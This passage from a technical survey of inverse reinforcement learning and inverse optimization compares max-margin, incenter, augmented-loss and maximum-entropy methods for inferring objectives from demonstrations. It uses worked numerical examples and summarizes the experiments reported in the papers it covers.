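The constraints g(s,a) ≥ 0 are the optimality conditions from before, so π remains optimal. In each state, the minimum is the gap between π and the best alternative action, and the objective adds up these gaps over all states. The minimum is not linear, but replacing it with a new variable that cannot exceed any of the gaps in that state turns the problem into a linear program. Lecture slides for the course *Markov Decision Processes* instead define the margin as a gap between whole policies, which requires one constraint per policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Comparing single actions requires only one constraint for each state and alternative action.

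Doubling R doubles every gap, so without the bound Rmax the analyst could increase the margin indefinitely. The value of Rmax affects only the scale of the answer. The penalty λ‖R‖₁ favours rewards that are zero in most states. It reflects an assumption that simple rewards are more plausible, which the analyst can't confirm from the demonstrations.

In the three-option process, suppose that the agent goes to A, with γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1. The agent has a real choice only at the start, so the sum has a single term, 10(R(A) − max(R(B), R(C))), where 10 is 1/(1 − γ). The solution depends on λ:

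| Penalty λ | R(A) | R(B) | R(C) | Gap at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 20 |
| Between 5 and 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Above 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising R(A) by 1 adds 10 to the gap and λ to the penalty. Lowering R(B) and R(C) by 1 also adds 10 to the gap, but it adds 2λ to the penalty because both rewards must fall to widen the gap. The start state's reward doesn't affect the gap, so it is zero at the optimum for any positive λ.

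The optimal reward jumps from the bound to zero at λ = 10 instead of shrinking gradually, because the gap and the penalty both grow in proportion to R. If some reward has a gap larger than its penalty, doubling that reward improves the objective value, so the optimum is at the bound. If no reward does, zero is optimal.

Zhu and colleagues derive a general threshold for λ, at or above which zero is optimal:

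λmax = min ‖z‖∞ over all subgradients z of the negative total gap at R = 0.

A *subgradient* is a generalized slope for a function with kinks. The threshold equals the largest total gap that any reward with a 1-norm of 1 can produce, which is 10 in the example. It depends heavily on the problem. With γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9, the threshold is 2, so keeping λ = 3 from the earlier calculation would give a reward of zero. To get the sparsest reward that is still informative, Zhu and colleagues suggest searching for a λ just below the threshold by repeatedly halving an interval.

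The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) reproduces results from one of Ng and Russell's grid worlds, in which only one state has a reward. The estimated reward becomes simpler as the penalty weight λ increases. This is a favourable test because the penalty encourages rewards that are nonzero in few states.

Zhu and colleagues tested the program on a 16-by-16 grid in which 10% of moves went in a random direction. With λ = 2, the cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and a random reward scores around 0. The best policy under the recovered reward matched the demonstrated policy in 94% of states. Since the constraints make the demonstrated action optimal in every state, the mismatches in the other 6% are probably ties, unless they come from rounding in the solver. The program permits ties because it maximizes the sum of the gaps,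 so a large gap in one state can compensate for no gap in another.

### Abbeel and Ng's max-margin step

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare whole policies but avoid listing them all. They assume that the reward is w·φ(s), a weighted sum of known features of the state. The *feature expectations* μ(π) are the expected discounted totals of these features under policy π, so the value of the policy is w·μ(π). The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and keeps a list of the policies found so far. In each round, it solves the problem

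maximize t subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ_j + t for every policy j on the list, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1,

where μ_E are the expert's feature expectations. It then computes the best policy for the resulting w, adds it to the list and repeats. It stops when t falls to a small tolerance ε.

Setting w = 0 satisfies all the constraints with a margin of t = 0, but it is not optimal if some w gives the expert a positive margin over every policy on the list. Scaling up that w increases t, so the solution has length exactly 1. The norm bound is needed only to keep t finite. The convex constraint ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 is enough because the margin, unlike the suboptimality loss, gets worse as the weights shrink.

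The step is a quadratic program. Abbeel and Ng point out that it is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Geometrically, t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest mixture of the policies on the list, and w points from that mixture towards μ_E.

For a single choice among A, B and C, the features of each option take the place of the feature expectations, and the cost vector is θ = −w. If the decision-maker picks A and the list contains B and C, the constraints are

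θ1 ≥ t and θ1 + 2θ2 ≥ t.

Since θ1 cannot exceed 1, neither can t, and only θ = (1, 0) reaches that value, with a margin of 1 over both rivals. The inferred objective gives the second feature no weight, so B and C are equally bad even though C has two more units of it. The zero weight also depends on the norm. If the analyst bounds the ∞-norm instead, all the objectives from (1, 0) to (1, 1) have a margin of 1.

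### Matching the expert without finding its reward

Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". The noisy data from earlier, with 79 choices of A, 15 of B and 6 of C, show how far off the reward can be. The average features of these choices are (0.21, 0.12). If the list starts with B, the rounds are:

| Options on the list | Margin t | Inferred θ | Best option under θ |
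|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.80 | (0.99, −0.15) | A |
| A, B | 0.12 | (0, −1) | C |
| A, B, C | 0 | zero is a solution | all of them |

The last nonzero objective, (0, −1), implies that the decision-maker wants as much of the second feature as possible. C is the best option under this objective, although the decision-maker chose it only 6 times out of 100. But the algorithm outputs a set of policies rather than this objective. Choosing A, B and C with probabilities of 0.79, 0.15 and 0.06 exactly reproduces the decision-maker's average features. This mixture therefore has the same expected cost as the decision-maker's choices under every θ, including the true one.

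The general guarantee works the same way. When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the listed policies has feature expectations μ within ε of μ_E. If the true weights are w*, the difference in value is

|w*·μ − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖₂ ‖μ − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.

The last step requires the length of w* to be at most 1, which Abbeel and Ng ensure by assuming that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1. The argument does not use the inferred w. They prove that the algorithm stops after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. If the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest approximation error.

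Their experiments also measured success by the policy, using the distance between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations in 128-by-128 grid worlds with 64 features. They compared the max-margin step with a simpler *projection* method, which sets w to the difference between μ_E and a point built up from earlier policies. The two converged at similar rates, with projection slightly faster. Since the projection method does not maximize a margin over all the listed policies, the exact margin does not seem essential for imitation. There is no corresponding guarantee that the learned w reflects what the expert values.

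### The gap to one poor policy

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, let the analyst choose which policy to compare with the demonstrator's. Using recorded trajectories, with no further access to the environment, they first estimate the set of rewards, bounded between −1 and 1, under which the demonstrator is optimal to within a tolerance. The zero reward is always in this set. From this set, they select the reward that maximizes the gap in value between the demonstrator's policy and a deliberately poor one, such as one that chooses actions uniformly at random.

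If the alternative policy is fixed, the margin is linear in the reward, so the problem is a linear program. Kim and colleagues reason that a uniformly random policy is a safe choice of alternative because it is unlikely to be optimal unless all actions have the same expected reward.

It is not a neutral choice, however. If the decision-maker picks A and the analyst bounds the 2-norm of θ by 1, the rival determines the weights:

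| Rival | Inferred θ | Gap | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | (0.45, 0.89) | 2.24 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| A, B or C at random | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.94 | 0.71 | 2.12 |

The random alternative policy has average features of (2/3, 2/3), so the objective points in that direction. The resulting ranking of B and C happens to be plausible, but it comes from the features of the available options, not from the decision-maker's behavior. With a separate reward for each action, B and C are no longer ranked at all. Kim and colleagues set the reward to zero for any action that does not occur in the data, so if the demonstrator always goes to A, B and C both have a reward of zero.

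When choices are noisy, the answer also depends on the tolerance, which is the average loss the analyst allows. For the 79, 15 and 6 choices, suppose that both weights are between −1 and 1 and the rival chooses at random. A tolerance of 0 leaves only (0, 0), a tolerance of 0.1 gives (0, 0.83), and a tolerance of 0.33 gives (1, 1). The analyst must therefore decide how suboptimal the demonstrator may be before the gap can exclude zero.

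In their experiments, Kim and colleagues used random environments with ten states and two actions, whose true rewards were 1.0 and 0.9 in every state. The simulated demonstrator chose the better action 52% of the time, barely more often than the random rival policy. Two thirds of the trajectories came from the demonstrator and the rest from the rival. For each sample size, they ran 200 trials and compared optimal behaviour under the inferred and true rewards. Their method generally had smaller errors than a maximum-likelihood method, and a tight tolerance worked better than one ten times larger. These errors measure whether the inferred reward leads to the right actions, not whether the method recovered the small difference between 1.0 and 0.9, which maximizing the gap tends to exaggerate.

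The framework can also use human judgments about which of two trajectories is better. Conflicting judgments can again make the zero reward the best fit, so Kim and colleagues allow some error in each comparison. In the experiment that used only comparisons, they set the allowed error to −0.01, which requires the preferred trajectory to score at least 0.01 higher than the other. This fixed margin excludes the zero reward.

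### What an equal margin assumes

Maximizing the margin treats the demonstrated choice as much better than the next best one. A decision-maker may have chosen A because it was only slightly better than B, or because the two were equal and A came first. If the true objective is (0, 1), A and B tie, and a decision-maker who always picks A in a tie produces the same data as one who dislikes B. The max-margin answer is still (1, 0), under which B is as bad as C.

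An equal margin also treats every mistake as equally serious. Suppose the decision-maker could also have chosen D = (0, 0.1), which has the same amount of the first feature as A and slightly more of the second. The margin over D is 0.1θ2, so θ2 must be large for the margin over D to match the margin over B. The inferred objective changes from (1, 0) to about (0.10, 0.995), which gives the second feature ten times the weight of the first. Yet the only new information is that the decision-maker chose A over an almost identical option. A method that required smaller margins over more similar alternatives would avoid this problem.

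The example also shows that only the closest rivals affect the solution. Moving C further away changes nothing, but adding or omitting a close rival can change the weights completely. In Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the starting policy influences which rivals are listed. If the decision-maker always picks A, the inferred objective is (0.45, 0.89) when the list starts with C and (1, 0) when it starts with B. In both cases A is the best option under the inferred objective, so the algorithm stops in the next round without considering the remaining option.

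Ng and Russell's program includes every alternative action, but it weights the gap in every state equally, so a state that the agent almost never reaches counts as much as one it visits constantly.

### Strict separability and ties

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require a positive gap in every state instead of maximizing the sum. Their program is

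minimize ‖R‖₁ subject to g(s,a) ≥ 1 for every state and alternative action.

Setting θ = 0 violates the constraints because every gap is then 0. The choice of 1 as the minimum gap only fixes the scale of θ. In the three-option example with A demonstrated, the problem is to minimize |θ1| + |θ2| subject to θ1 ≥ 1 and θ1 + 2θ2 ≥ 1. The solution is again (1, 0).

The program has a solution only if the problem satisfies *β-strict separability*: for some β > 0, a reward with a 1-norm of 1 must give a gap of at least β in every state, for every alternative action. Komanduru and Honorio explain this condition geometrically. Each inequality g(s,a) ≥ 0 has a vector of coefficients on R, and the outcome depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of these vectors, the smallest convex set that contains them. The running example can produce all the cases:

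| Demonstrated options | Position of the origin | Consistent objectives | Positive margin possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | outside the hull | the 117-degree wedge | yes |
| A and B | on its boundary | zero and positive multiples of (0, 1) | no |
| A, B and C | inside it | only zero | no |

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proves a related result for tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards that are linear in known features. If no hyperplane separates the relevant sets of features at any step, the only feasible reward is zero everywhere.

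The row with A and B shows why hard margins fail when there are ties. For A to beat B by t, θ1 must be at least t, and for B to beat A by t, −θ1 must be at least t. Adding these inequalities gives t ≤ 0. Komanduru and Honorio's program then has no solution, while a program that maximizes t returns t = 0, with θ = 0 as an optimal solution. The useful objective (0, 1) makes both demonstrated options optimal and predicts that the decision-maker will avoid C, but its margin is also 0, so it scores no better than θ = 0. The same problem arises if two actions in some state have identical effects, because no state reward can make one better than the other. Komanduru and Honorio exclude that case by assumption.

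An analyst could instead require A and B to have equal costs and maximize only their margin over C. This gives (0, 1) with a margin of 2. But the analyst must then decide that A and B are really tied and that neither choice was an error. If the decision-maker also picks C once, there is no unchosen option left to define a margin.

When the analyst must estimate the transition probabilities from data, small errors can turn a near-tie into a preference for the wrong action, so a reward that fits the estimated environment may not fit the real one. Komanduru and Honorio prove that the number of samples sufficient to avoid this, with high probability, is proportional to 1/β², where β is the available margin. Halving the margin therefore quadruples this number, which becomes infinite at an exact tie.

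They tested the method on random, strictly separable problems with five states and five actions, and with seven of each, using a discount factor of only 0.1. With about as many samples as the theorem requires, their method almost always returned a reward under which the demonstrated policy was optimal in the real environment. Ng and Russell's program and three other methods succeeded much less often. The test checks only that every true gap is nonnegative, so a zero reward would pass. Their method's constraints exclude a zero reward, but the success rates still do not measure how informative the rewards are.

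Demonstrations can conflict because the agent's goal changes, rather than because of ties or mistakes. Zhu and colleagues simulated an agent on a 48-by-48 grid that chased a single reward, which moved to a random place whenever the agent collected it. The agent may move in different directions from the same position over the whole recording, so fitting one reward to all of it is likely to return zero. They split the 2,022 actions at the 48 changes of location and fitted a separate reward to each segment, using only the states visited in that segment. The highest estimated reward was in the right place in every segment, and 94% of the predicted actions matched the agent's. They supplied the times at which the goal changed, so the method did not have to distinguish a new goal from a mistake in this test.

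## Margins scaled by how different the alternative is

An equal margin gives the second feature ten times the weight of the first when the options include D = (0, 0.1), which is almost identical to A. Researchers in both fields found the same remedy, which is to require a larger margin over alternatives that differ more from the demonstration:

θ·(φ(x̂) − φ(x)) + d(x̂, x) ≤ 0 for every feasible x.

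The analyst chooses the distance d. If d is the straight-line distance between the two feature lists, A only has to beat D by 0.1, so θ2 ≥ 1 is enough and the answer becomes (1, 1).

Every degenerate objective fails this test, because the left-hand side then equals d, which is positive for any alternative that differs from the demonstration.

### Maximum margin planning

In inverse reinforcement learning, this idea came from robotics. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted a mobile robot to plan routes across open terrain the way a human teacher would. Their reward for a path y is w·f(y), where f(y) contains the total of each feature along the path. A loss L(y) measures how far y departs from the teacher's path. For n example paths y₁, …, yₙ, possibly on different maps, they solve

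minimize ½‖w‖² + (γ/n) Σᵢ ζᵢ

subject to w·fᵢ(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ w·fᵢ(y) + Lᵢ(y) for every path y on map i.

The slack ζᵢ lets an example miss its margin at a price set by γ, so inconsistent demonstrations do not make the problem unsolvable. (The full version also weights the examples and can square the slacks.)

A map has too many paths to list, but the loss is a sum over states and actions, so it can be treated as an extra reward. One natural loss counts the states on the planned path that the teacher did not visit. To find the path that comes closest to violating the constraint, the analyst adds this loss to the reward of each state and runs an ordinary planner. The algorithm then moves w towards the teacher's features and away from that path's features, and repeats. It starts at w = 0, where the planner returns the path with the largest loss. The difference between that path's features and the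 teacher's normally moves w away from zero.

Ratliff and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for scaling the margin. When planning problems arrive one at a time and some w meets all the margins, the learner's total loss grows more slowly than the number of problems. If all wrong paths required the same margin, the guarantee would be much weaker and depend on the size of the map.

In one test, the method learned from a single example path over a satellite image. When the example followed a road, the learned costs produced paths along roads in a separate region, and when it kept to the trees, they produced paths hidden among trees. In a second test, with laser measurements from a helicopter, the learned paths often matched the teacher's and avoided buildings and grass. A classifier that predicted the teacher's next move was right 70 to 85% of the time, but its complete paths matched the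 teacher's poorly. Hand-labelled costs looked reasonable on the map but led to significantly worse paths.

These results concern the paths the method produces and don't show that it recovers the teacher's preferences. Ratliff and colleagues describe their method as agnostic about whether the teacher has a reward function at all, so the learned costs are a means of reproducing the teacher's paths.

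### The incenter

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues derived a similar program from the geometry of the consistent set. This set is a cone, and each alternative gives it one flat side, on which the demonstration and that alternative tie. They choose the *incenter*, the vector in the cone that makes the largest angle with its nearest side.

For a vector θ of length 1, the sine of its angle to the side for alternative x is θ·(φ(x) − φ(x̂)) / ‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖. The incenter maximizes the smallest of these sines, r:

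maximize r subject to θ·(φ(x̂) − φ(x)) + r‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖ ≤ 0 for every feasible x, and ‖θ‖ = 1.

The norm equality makes this problem nonconvex, but the analyst can remove it. If the cone has an interior, the best r is positive, so every constraint can be divided by r. Let θ̄ = θ/r. Its length is 1/r, so maximizing r is the same as minimizing the length of θ̄:

minimize ‖θ̄‖ subject to θ̄·(φ(x̂) − φ(x)) + ‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖ ≤ 0 for every feasible x.

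This problem is convex. The margins now exclude zero, which was the purpose of the norm equality. An analyst who needs a vector of length 1 can rescale the answer.

The choice of A over B and C gives the constraints θ1 ≥ 1 and θ1 + 2θ2 ≥ √5. The shortest solution is (1, 0.618), which points along the bisector of the 117-degree wedge, about 58 degrees from each edge. Its length is 1.18, and its reciprocal, 0.85, is the sine of 58 degrees.

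Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues generalize the program by allowing any distance d, any convex penalty in place of the length of θ, and known restrictions such as nonnegative weights. They also add slack variables to handle inconsistent data. The resulting program is equivalent to maximum margin planning when the features are linear in x, the penalty is the Euclidean norm, and d is the *Hamming distance*, which counts the components in which two decisions differ.

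The small road network shows what this version does. Suppose the driver takes S–P–T. The route S–Q–T uses two other roads, so it differs in four components and must cost at least 4 more. The route S–P–Q–T shares the first road, differs in three components and must cost at least 3 more. The shortest cost vectors that satisfy these requirements are:

| Road | S–P | S–Q | P–Q | P–T | Q–T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
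| Any sign allowed | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −1.25 | 1.25 |
| No negative costs | 0 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.33 |

Minimizing the 2-norm removes any degenerate component from the answer, as in the upper row. The lower row is the upper row plus a degenerate cost, so both predict the same choices between any two junctions. A planner who read them as travel times would find them very different, particularly as the roads the driver used appear to take no time.

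### The choice of distance

The same single choice of A leads to a different objective under each distance:

| Distance | Required margin over B | Required margin over C | Inferred θ | Angle to the nearest edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 1 for any alternative | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 27° |
| Euclidean | 1 | 2.24 | (1, 0.618) | 58° |
| Sum of absolute differences | 1 | 3 | (1, 1) | 45° |
| Squared Euclidean | 1 | 5 | (1, 2) | 27° |

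In every row, the inferred costs of B and C equal the margins the analyst required. With the squared distance, for example, (1, 2) gives B a cost of 1 and C a cost of 5. The decision-maker's behaviour established only that A is at least as good as the other two. Everything else in the inferred costs comes from the analyst's choice of d, including the result that C is five times as bad as B.

The choice of distance also affects how much influence near-duplicates have. With the Euclidean distance, choosing A over (0, 0.1) requires θ2 ≥ 1, and so does choosing A over (0, 0.001), because the margin and the cost difference shrink in proportion and only the direction of the difference matters. With the squared distance, the required θ2 falls to 0.1 and then to 0.001, so a near-duplicate has almost no influence, and the answer for A, B, C and D remains (1, 2). This is an advantage if tiny differences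 between options are mostly measurement error, but it discards informative choices if the decision-maker deliberately chose between close options.

The result also depends on how the options are described. If each option has its own cost, a choice is a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and any two such lists are the same distance apart. The Euclidean version then gives A, B and C costs of (−0.94, 0.47, 0.47), which no longer rank B and C. Changing the units also changes the result, even if the description stays the same. If the second feature is time and the analyst switches from hours to minutes, the incenter's weight on an hour rises from 0.62 to about 59.5, while the weight on the first feature stays at 1.

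### Wrong truths and wrong data

The incenter was a response to an earlier proposal by Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021). In *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, they asked which cost vector an analyst should use to make a new decision on the expert's behalf. They measured *regret*, the true cost of the analyst's decision minus the lowest possible true cost. The analyst knows only that the true cost vector is in the consistent set, and the new decision problem may be the least favourable one possible.

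If the angle between the chosen vector and the true one is less than 90 degrees, the worst regret is provably the sine of that angle, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The best choice is therefore the *circumcenter*, the vector whose largest angle to any consistent vector is as small as possible. No method can guarantee a lower regret for all consistent sets with the same largest angle.

In two dimensions, the incenter and circumcenter of a wedge narrower than 180 degrees both lie on its bisector, so the choice of A gives (1, 0.618) for both. The value 0.85 is the size of the data error that the incenter can withstand, which should be high, but it is also the circumcenter's worst regret, which should be low. A wide wedge tolerates larger errors but leaves the analyst very uncertain about the true objective.

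With three features, the centers can differ. Suppose the decision-maker picks (0, 0, 0) over (0, 1, 0), (1, −2, 1) and (−1, −2, 1). The corners of the consistent cone point along (1, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2). The first two are 90 degrees apart, the widest angle of any pair, and the circumcenter lies halfway between them, at (0, 0, 1).

| Centre | Direction | Angle to the nearest side | Worst regret |
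|---|---|---|---|
| Circumcenter | (0, 0, 1) | 0° | 0.71 |
| Incenter | (0, 0.22, 1) | 13° | 0.72 |

The circumcenter puts no weight on the second feature, so the chosen option ties with (0, 1, 0). A slight error in the recorded features could make the circumcenter inconsistent with the choice. The incenter makes the chosen option strictly better than every alternative, and its worst-case regret here is barely higher than the circumcenter's.

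Besbes and colleagues found that a circumcenter on the boundary also causes trouble when an analyst makes a series of decisions and sees the expert's choice after each one. If the next choice is between (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −0.01), the analyst picks the second because it is better by 0.01 under the circumcenter. But if the true cost is proportional to (0, 0.5, 1), this is a substantial mistake. The expert's choice of (0, 0, 0) then shows only that θ2 ≥ 0.01θ3, which removes a thin slice of the cone. An adversary can keep posing such choices, so that the analyst keeps making large mistakes and learns almost nothing from them. Total regret can then grow in proportion to the number of decisions. Besbes and colleagues avoid this by enclosing the consistent set in a smoother cone with an elliptical cross-section and using that cone's axis. With further adjustments, regret grows only with the logarithm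 of the number of decisions.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues raise two other objections to the circumcenter. Computing the largest angle between a candidate vector and the consistent set is NP-hard in general, while the incenter can be found by solving a convex problem. The circumcenter is also undefined when zero is the only consistent objective, which is common with noisy data. Their argument that errors in the data are the more practical concern is reasonable for prediction, but it does not make the incenter a better estimate of the true objective. If the true objective is on an edge of the cone because the decision-maker was indifferent, a method that picks a vector in the middle will miss it.

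### A loss that is positive at zero

For inconsistent data, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues turn the margins into the *augmented suboptimality loss*:

ℓ(θ) = max over feasible x of [θ·(φ(x̂) − φ(x)) + d(x̂, x)].

Without d, this is the ordinary suboptimality loss. Including d makes the loss at θ = 0 equal to the largest distance from the demonstration to any alternative, so shrinking θ no longer drives the loss to zero. If the demonstration is A and d is the Euclidean distance, the loss at θ = 0 is 2.24, the distance from A to C. The vector (0.1, 0.06) has nearly the same direction as (1, 0.618) and also makes A optimal, but its loss is about 2.02 because its margins are too small.

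The augmented loss is also an upper bound on the *predictability loss*, the distance from the demonstration to the nearest decision that is optimal under θ. The predictability loss measures fit by comparing decisions directly, but it has the same trivial minimum at θ = 0 as the suboptimality loss. It is also hard to minimize, whereas the augmented loss is convex.

On the noisy data, with 79 choices of A, 15 of B and 6 of C, the average augmented loss is 2.20 at zero and reaches its minimum of 0.57 at (1, 0.618). The minimum is at the same point when the decision-maker always picks A, so the 21 choices of B and C don't change the answer. The flat and squared distances also give the same answers as before, (1, 0) and (1, 2). All three objectives make A the only optimal option, whereas the suboptimality loss with a norm constraint produced ties.

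The drawback of this stability is that the answer would be the same with 60 choices of A, 5 of B and 35 of C, or with any other split in which A has a majority. The loss uses the frequencies only to determine which option is best, so it discards any evidence they give about how the other two rank.

θ = 0 can minimise the loss even when the loss there is positive. Suppose the decision-maker picks A half the time and C half the time. At θ = 0 the average loss is 2.24. Lowering A's objective value relative to C's reduces the loss on the choices of A but raises it by at least as much on the choices of C, so no objective has a lower average loss than θ = 0. The useful objective (1, −0.5), under which A and C tie and B is worse, also has an average loss of 2.24, so any penalty on the length of θ will favour zero.

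If the decision-maker instead alternates between A and B, the result depends on the distance. With the Euclidean distance, the loss is 2.12 at zero and 1 at (0, 0.618), an objective that makes A and B equal and C worse. Because C is farther from both chosen options than they are from each other, the scaled loss can separate this objective from zero, which equal hard margins could not do. With a flat distance, zero is again among the minimizers.

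### How a regularizer brings zero back

In practice, analysts usually add a penalty κR(θ), where R is small for short vectors, to keep the weights from fitting noise. This penalty pulls θ towards zero while the margins push it away. For a single choice of A with the Euclidean distance, the outcome depends on κ and on whether the penalty squares the norm:

| κ | θ with penalty ½‖θ‖² | θ with penalty ‖θ‖ |
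|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.62) | (1, 0.62) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.62) | (0.36, 0.62) |
| 3 | (0.33, 0.62) | (0, 0) |
| 10 | (0.1, 0.2) | (0, 0) |

With the squared penalty, the answer never quite reaches zero here, because the penalty's slope vanishes at zero while the loss's slope does not. Above κ = 3.24 the answer is (1, 2)/κ, which gets shorter as κ grows but still predicts A. Its direction has changed from (1, 0.618) to (1, 2), because a heavy penalty makes the answer too short to meet both margins. It therefore points towards the farthest alternative, C, and B has less influence.

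With the unsquared penalty, the answer is exactly zero once κ reaches 2.24, the length of the vector from A to C. In general, the threshold is the length of the average difference between each demonstration's features and those of its farthest alternative. If two alternatives are equally far, the threshold uses the combination with the smallest length. In the noisy data, some of these differences cancel, and the threshold falls to 1.91. With equal numbers of A and C, they cancel completely, so the threshold is zero. This is also the case in which the squared penalty returns exactly zero.

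Ratliff and colleagues and Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues both suggest that an analyst with a prior guess can instead penalize the distance from that guess. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues recommend choosing κ by testing predictions on held-out data, which should expose a zero answer because it doesn't favor any prediction over another.

### Tests on simulated decisions

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues compared seven methods on consistent data. A simulated expert made yes-or-no decisions on six variables under four constraints, with new constraints for each decision. The methods learned from up to 100 of these decisions and then predicted new ones. The researchers repeated this with ten random true cost vectors. Three methods, the incenter and the elliptical versions of both centres, clearly did better than the other four at recovering the true cost, reproducing the expert's decisions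 and keeping the cost of the predicted decisions low.

| Method | Time for the whole experiment (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Any consistent vector of unit length | 69 |
| Incenter | 98 |
| Cutting planes | 206 |
| Predictability loss | 236 |
| Elliptical incenter | 915 |
| Circumcenter | 1,323 |
| Elliptical circumcenter | 1,345 |

The plain circumcenter was slow, and it was less accurate than the incenter. The researchers suggest that the three best methods did well because they choose vectors inside the consistent set rather than on its boundary. However, the test favours such methods because the true costs were drawn uniformly from a box. They were therefore almost never on the boundary of the consistent set, where the costs of a real decision-maker who is indifferent to something would be.

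In the noisy test, the expert's problem had ten variables and eight constraints, and the true weights could be negative. The researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every weight before each training decision, so probably no single objective fitted all the decisions. They compared the augmented loss, using a very light squared penalty (κ = 0.001), to the suboptimality loss under ‖θ‖∞ = 1, which required solving 20 linear programs. Minimizing the augmented loss gave better predictions and recovered the true cost more accurately, in about the same time (241 seconds, against 230 for the suboptimality loss). Minimizing the predictability loss took 6,192 seconds and also gave worse results.

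A third test mixed six yes-or-no variables with six continuous ones. The augmented loss outperformed the alternatives even without a norm constraint or a penalty, requiring only that weights be nonnegative. The margins were therefore enough to keep the answer away from zero. Measuring distance on the yes-or-no variables alone worked nearly as well as measuring it on all twelve, and took 694 seconds instead of 7,060.

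That shortcut failed on real data. In an appendix, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues apply the method to 198 breast cancer patients. They treat each outcome as an expert's decision about whether the disease will recur and, depending on the answer, how many months it will take to recur or how many months the patient will stay free of it. The number of months was off by 51 on average when the distance covered only recurrence, and by 27 when it also covered the months, about the same as for a standard regression. The error rate for recurrence hardly changed, at 20% and 21%. A distance that leaves out part of the decision requires no margin there, so the method can fit that part badly. Nobody chose these outcomes, so the test measures prediction, not the recovery of preferences.

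### Delivery routes

The largest test so far is in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues, 2023), which applied the augmented loss to Amazon drivers' delivery routes, with the sum of absolute differences as the distance. Amazon released thousands of these routes in 2021 and invited researchers to build models that would choose routes as the drivers did.

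A route is a list with a zero or a one for each possible link between stops, so its distance from the driver's route is a linear function of the list. To find the alternative that sets the loss, the analyst therefore adds 1 to the cost of every link the driver used, subtracts 1 from the cost of every other link, and solves an ordinary routing problem. Ratliff and colleagues used this method with their planner. The same software can then both learn the costs and plan new routes.

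The model's cost is θ·x + h(x), with nonnegative θ. The analyst sets h in advance, for example to discourage patterns that drivers avoid. At θ = 0 the objective is h, which still ranks routes, so the zero vector is no longer degenerate. Multiplying θ by 10 now also changes the predictions, because it changes the balance between the learned costs and h.

The final model learned the drivers' preferences between zones of a city and scored 0.0302, which ranks second against the 48 models that reached the final round. The winning entry derives its rules from similar past routes, so it needs the whole training set each time it plans a new route, whereas the inverse optimization model needs only its learned weights. Training took a few minutes with an approximate solver and part of the data. The rank can't be attributed to the scaled margin alone, because the model also used penalties that the researchers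 designed after studying the drivers' habits.

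## Entropy terms and noisy choice

A scaled margin gives the same objective whether the demonstrator's second most frequent choice is B or C, as long as the majority of choices are A. Maximum entropy methods use the frequencies of all the choices. They assume that better options are more probable, rather than that the demonstrator always picks the best one. The zero objective then predicts that all options are equally probable, which data can contradict. These methods remain in use, for example in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

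### The most random behaviour that matches

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address an ambiguity in Abbeel and Ng's method, which looks for behaviour with the same average features as the demonstrator's. When the demonstrator is imperfect, many mixtures of policies have those averages. Among the distributions with those averages, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest *entropy*, −Σ p(x) log p(x), which is zero when one option is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. They argue that any other distribution would show preferences that the features do not imply.

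For a single choice, with φ̄ for the demonstrator's average features, the problem is to

maximize −Σ p(x) log p(x) subject to Σ p(x)φ(x) = φ̄ and Σ p(x) = 1.

Attach a multiplier θ to the feature constraint and set the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero. Then log p(x) equals −θ·φ(x) plus a constant, so

p(x) = exp(−θ·φ(x)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(−θ·φ(x)) over all the options. This is the *softmax* rule, under which each extra unit of cost divides an option's odds by e. The multipliers of the matching constraints have become the weights of a cost. (For a reward, the signs are reversed.)

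In the noisy example, with 79% of choices going to A, 15% to B and 6% to C, the average features are (0.21, 0.12). Three probabilities that add up to 1 and match two averages leave no freedom, so the matching distribution is 79, 15 and 6%. The weights follow from the ratios:

θ1 = log(79/15) ≈ 1.66 and θ2 = ½ log(15/6) ≈ 0.46.

Entropy matters more when the features are less informative. If the analyst records only the first feature, matching requires only that B and C have a combined probability of 21%. Maximizing entropy then gives each 10.5%, and the weight on the first feature becomes 2.02.

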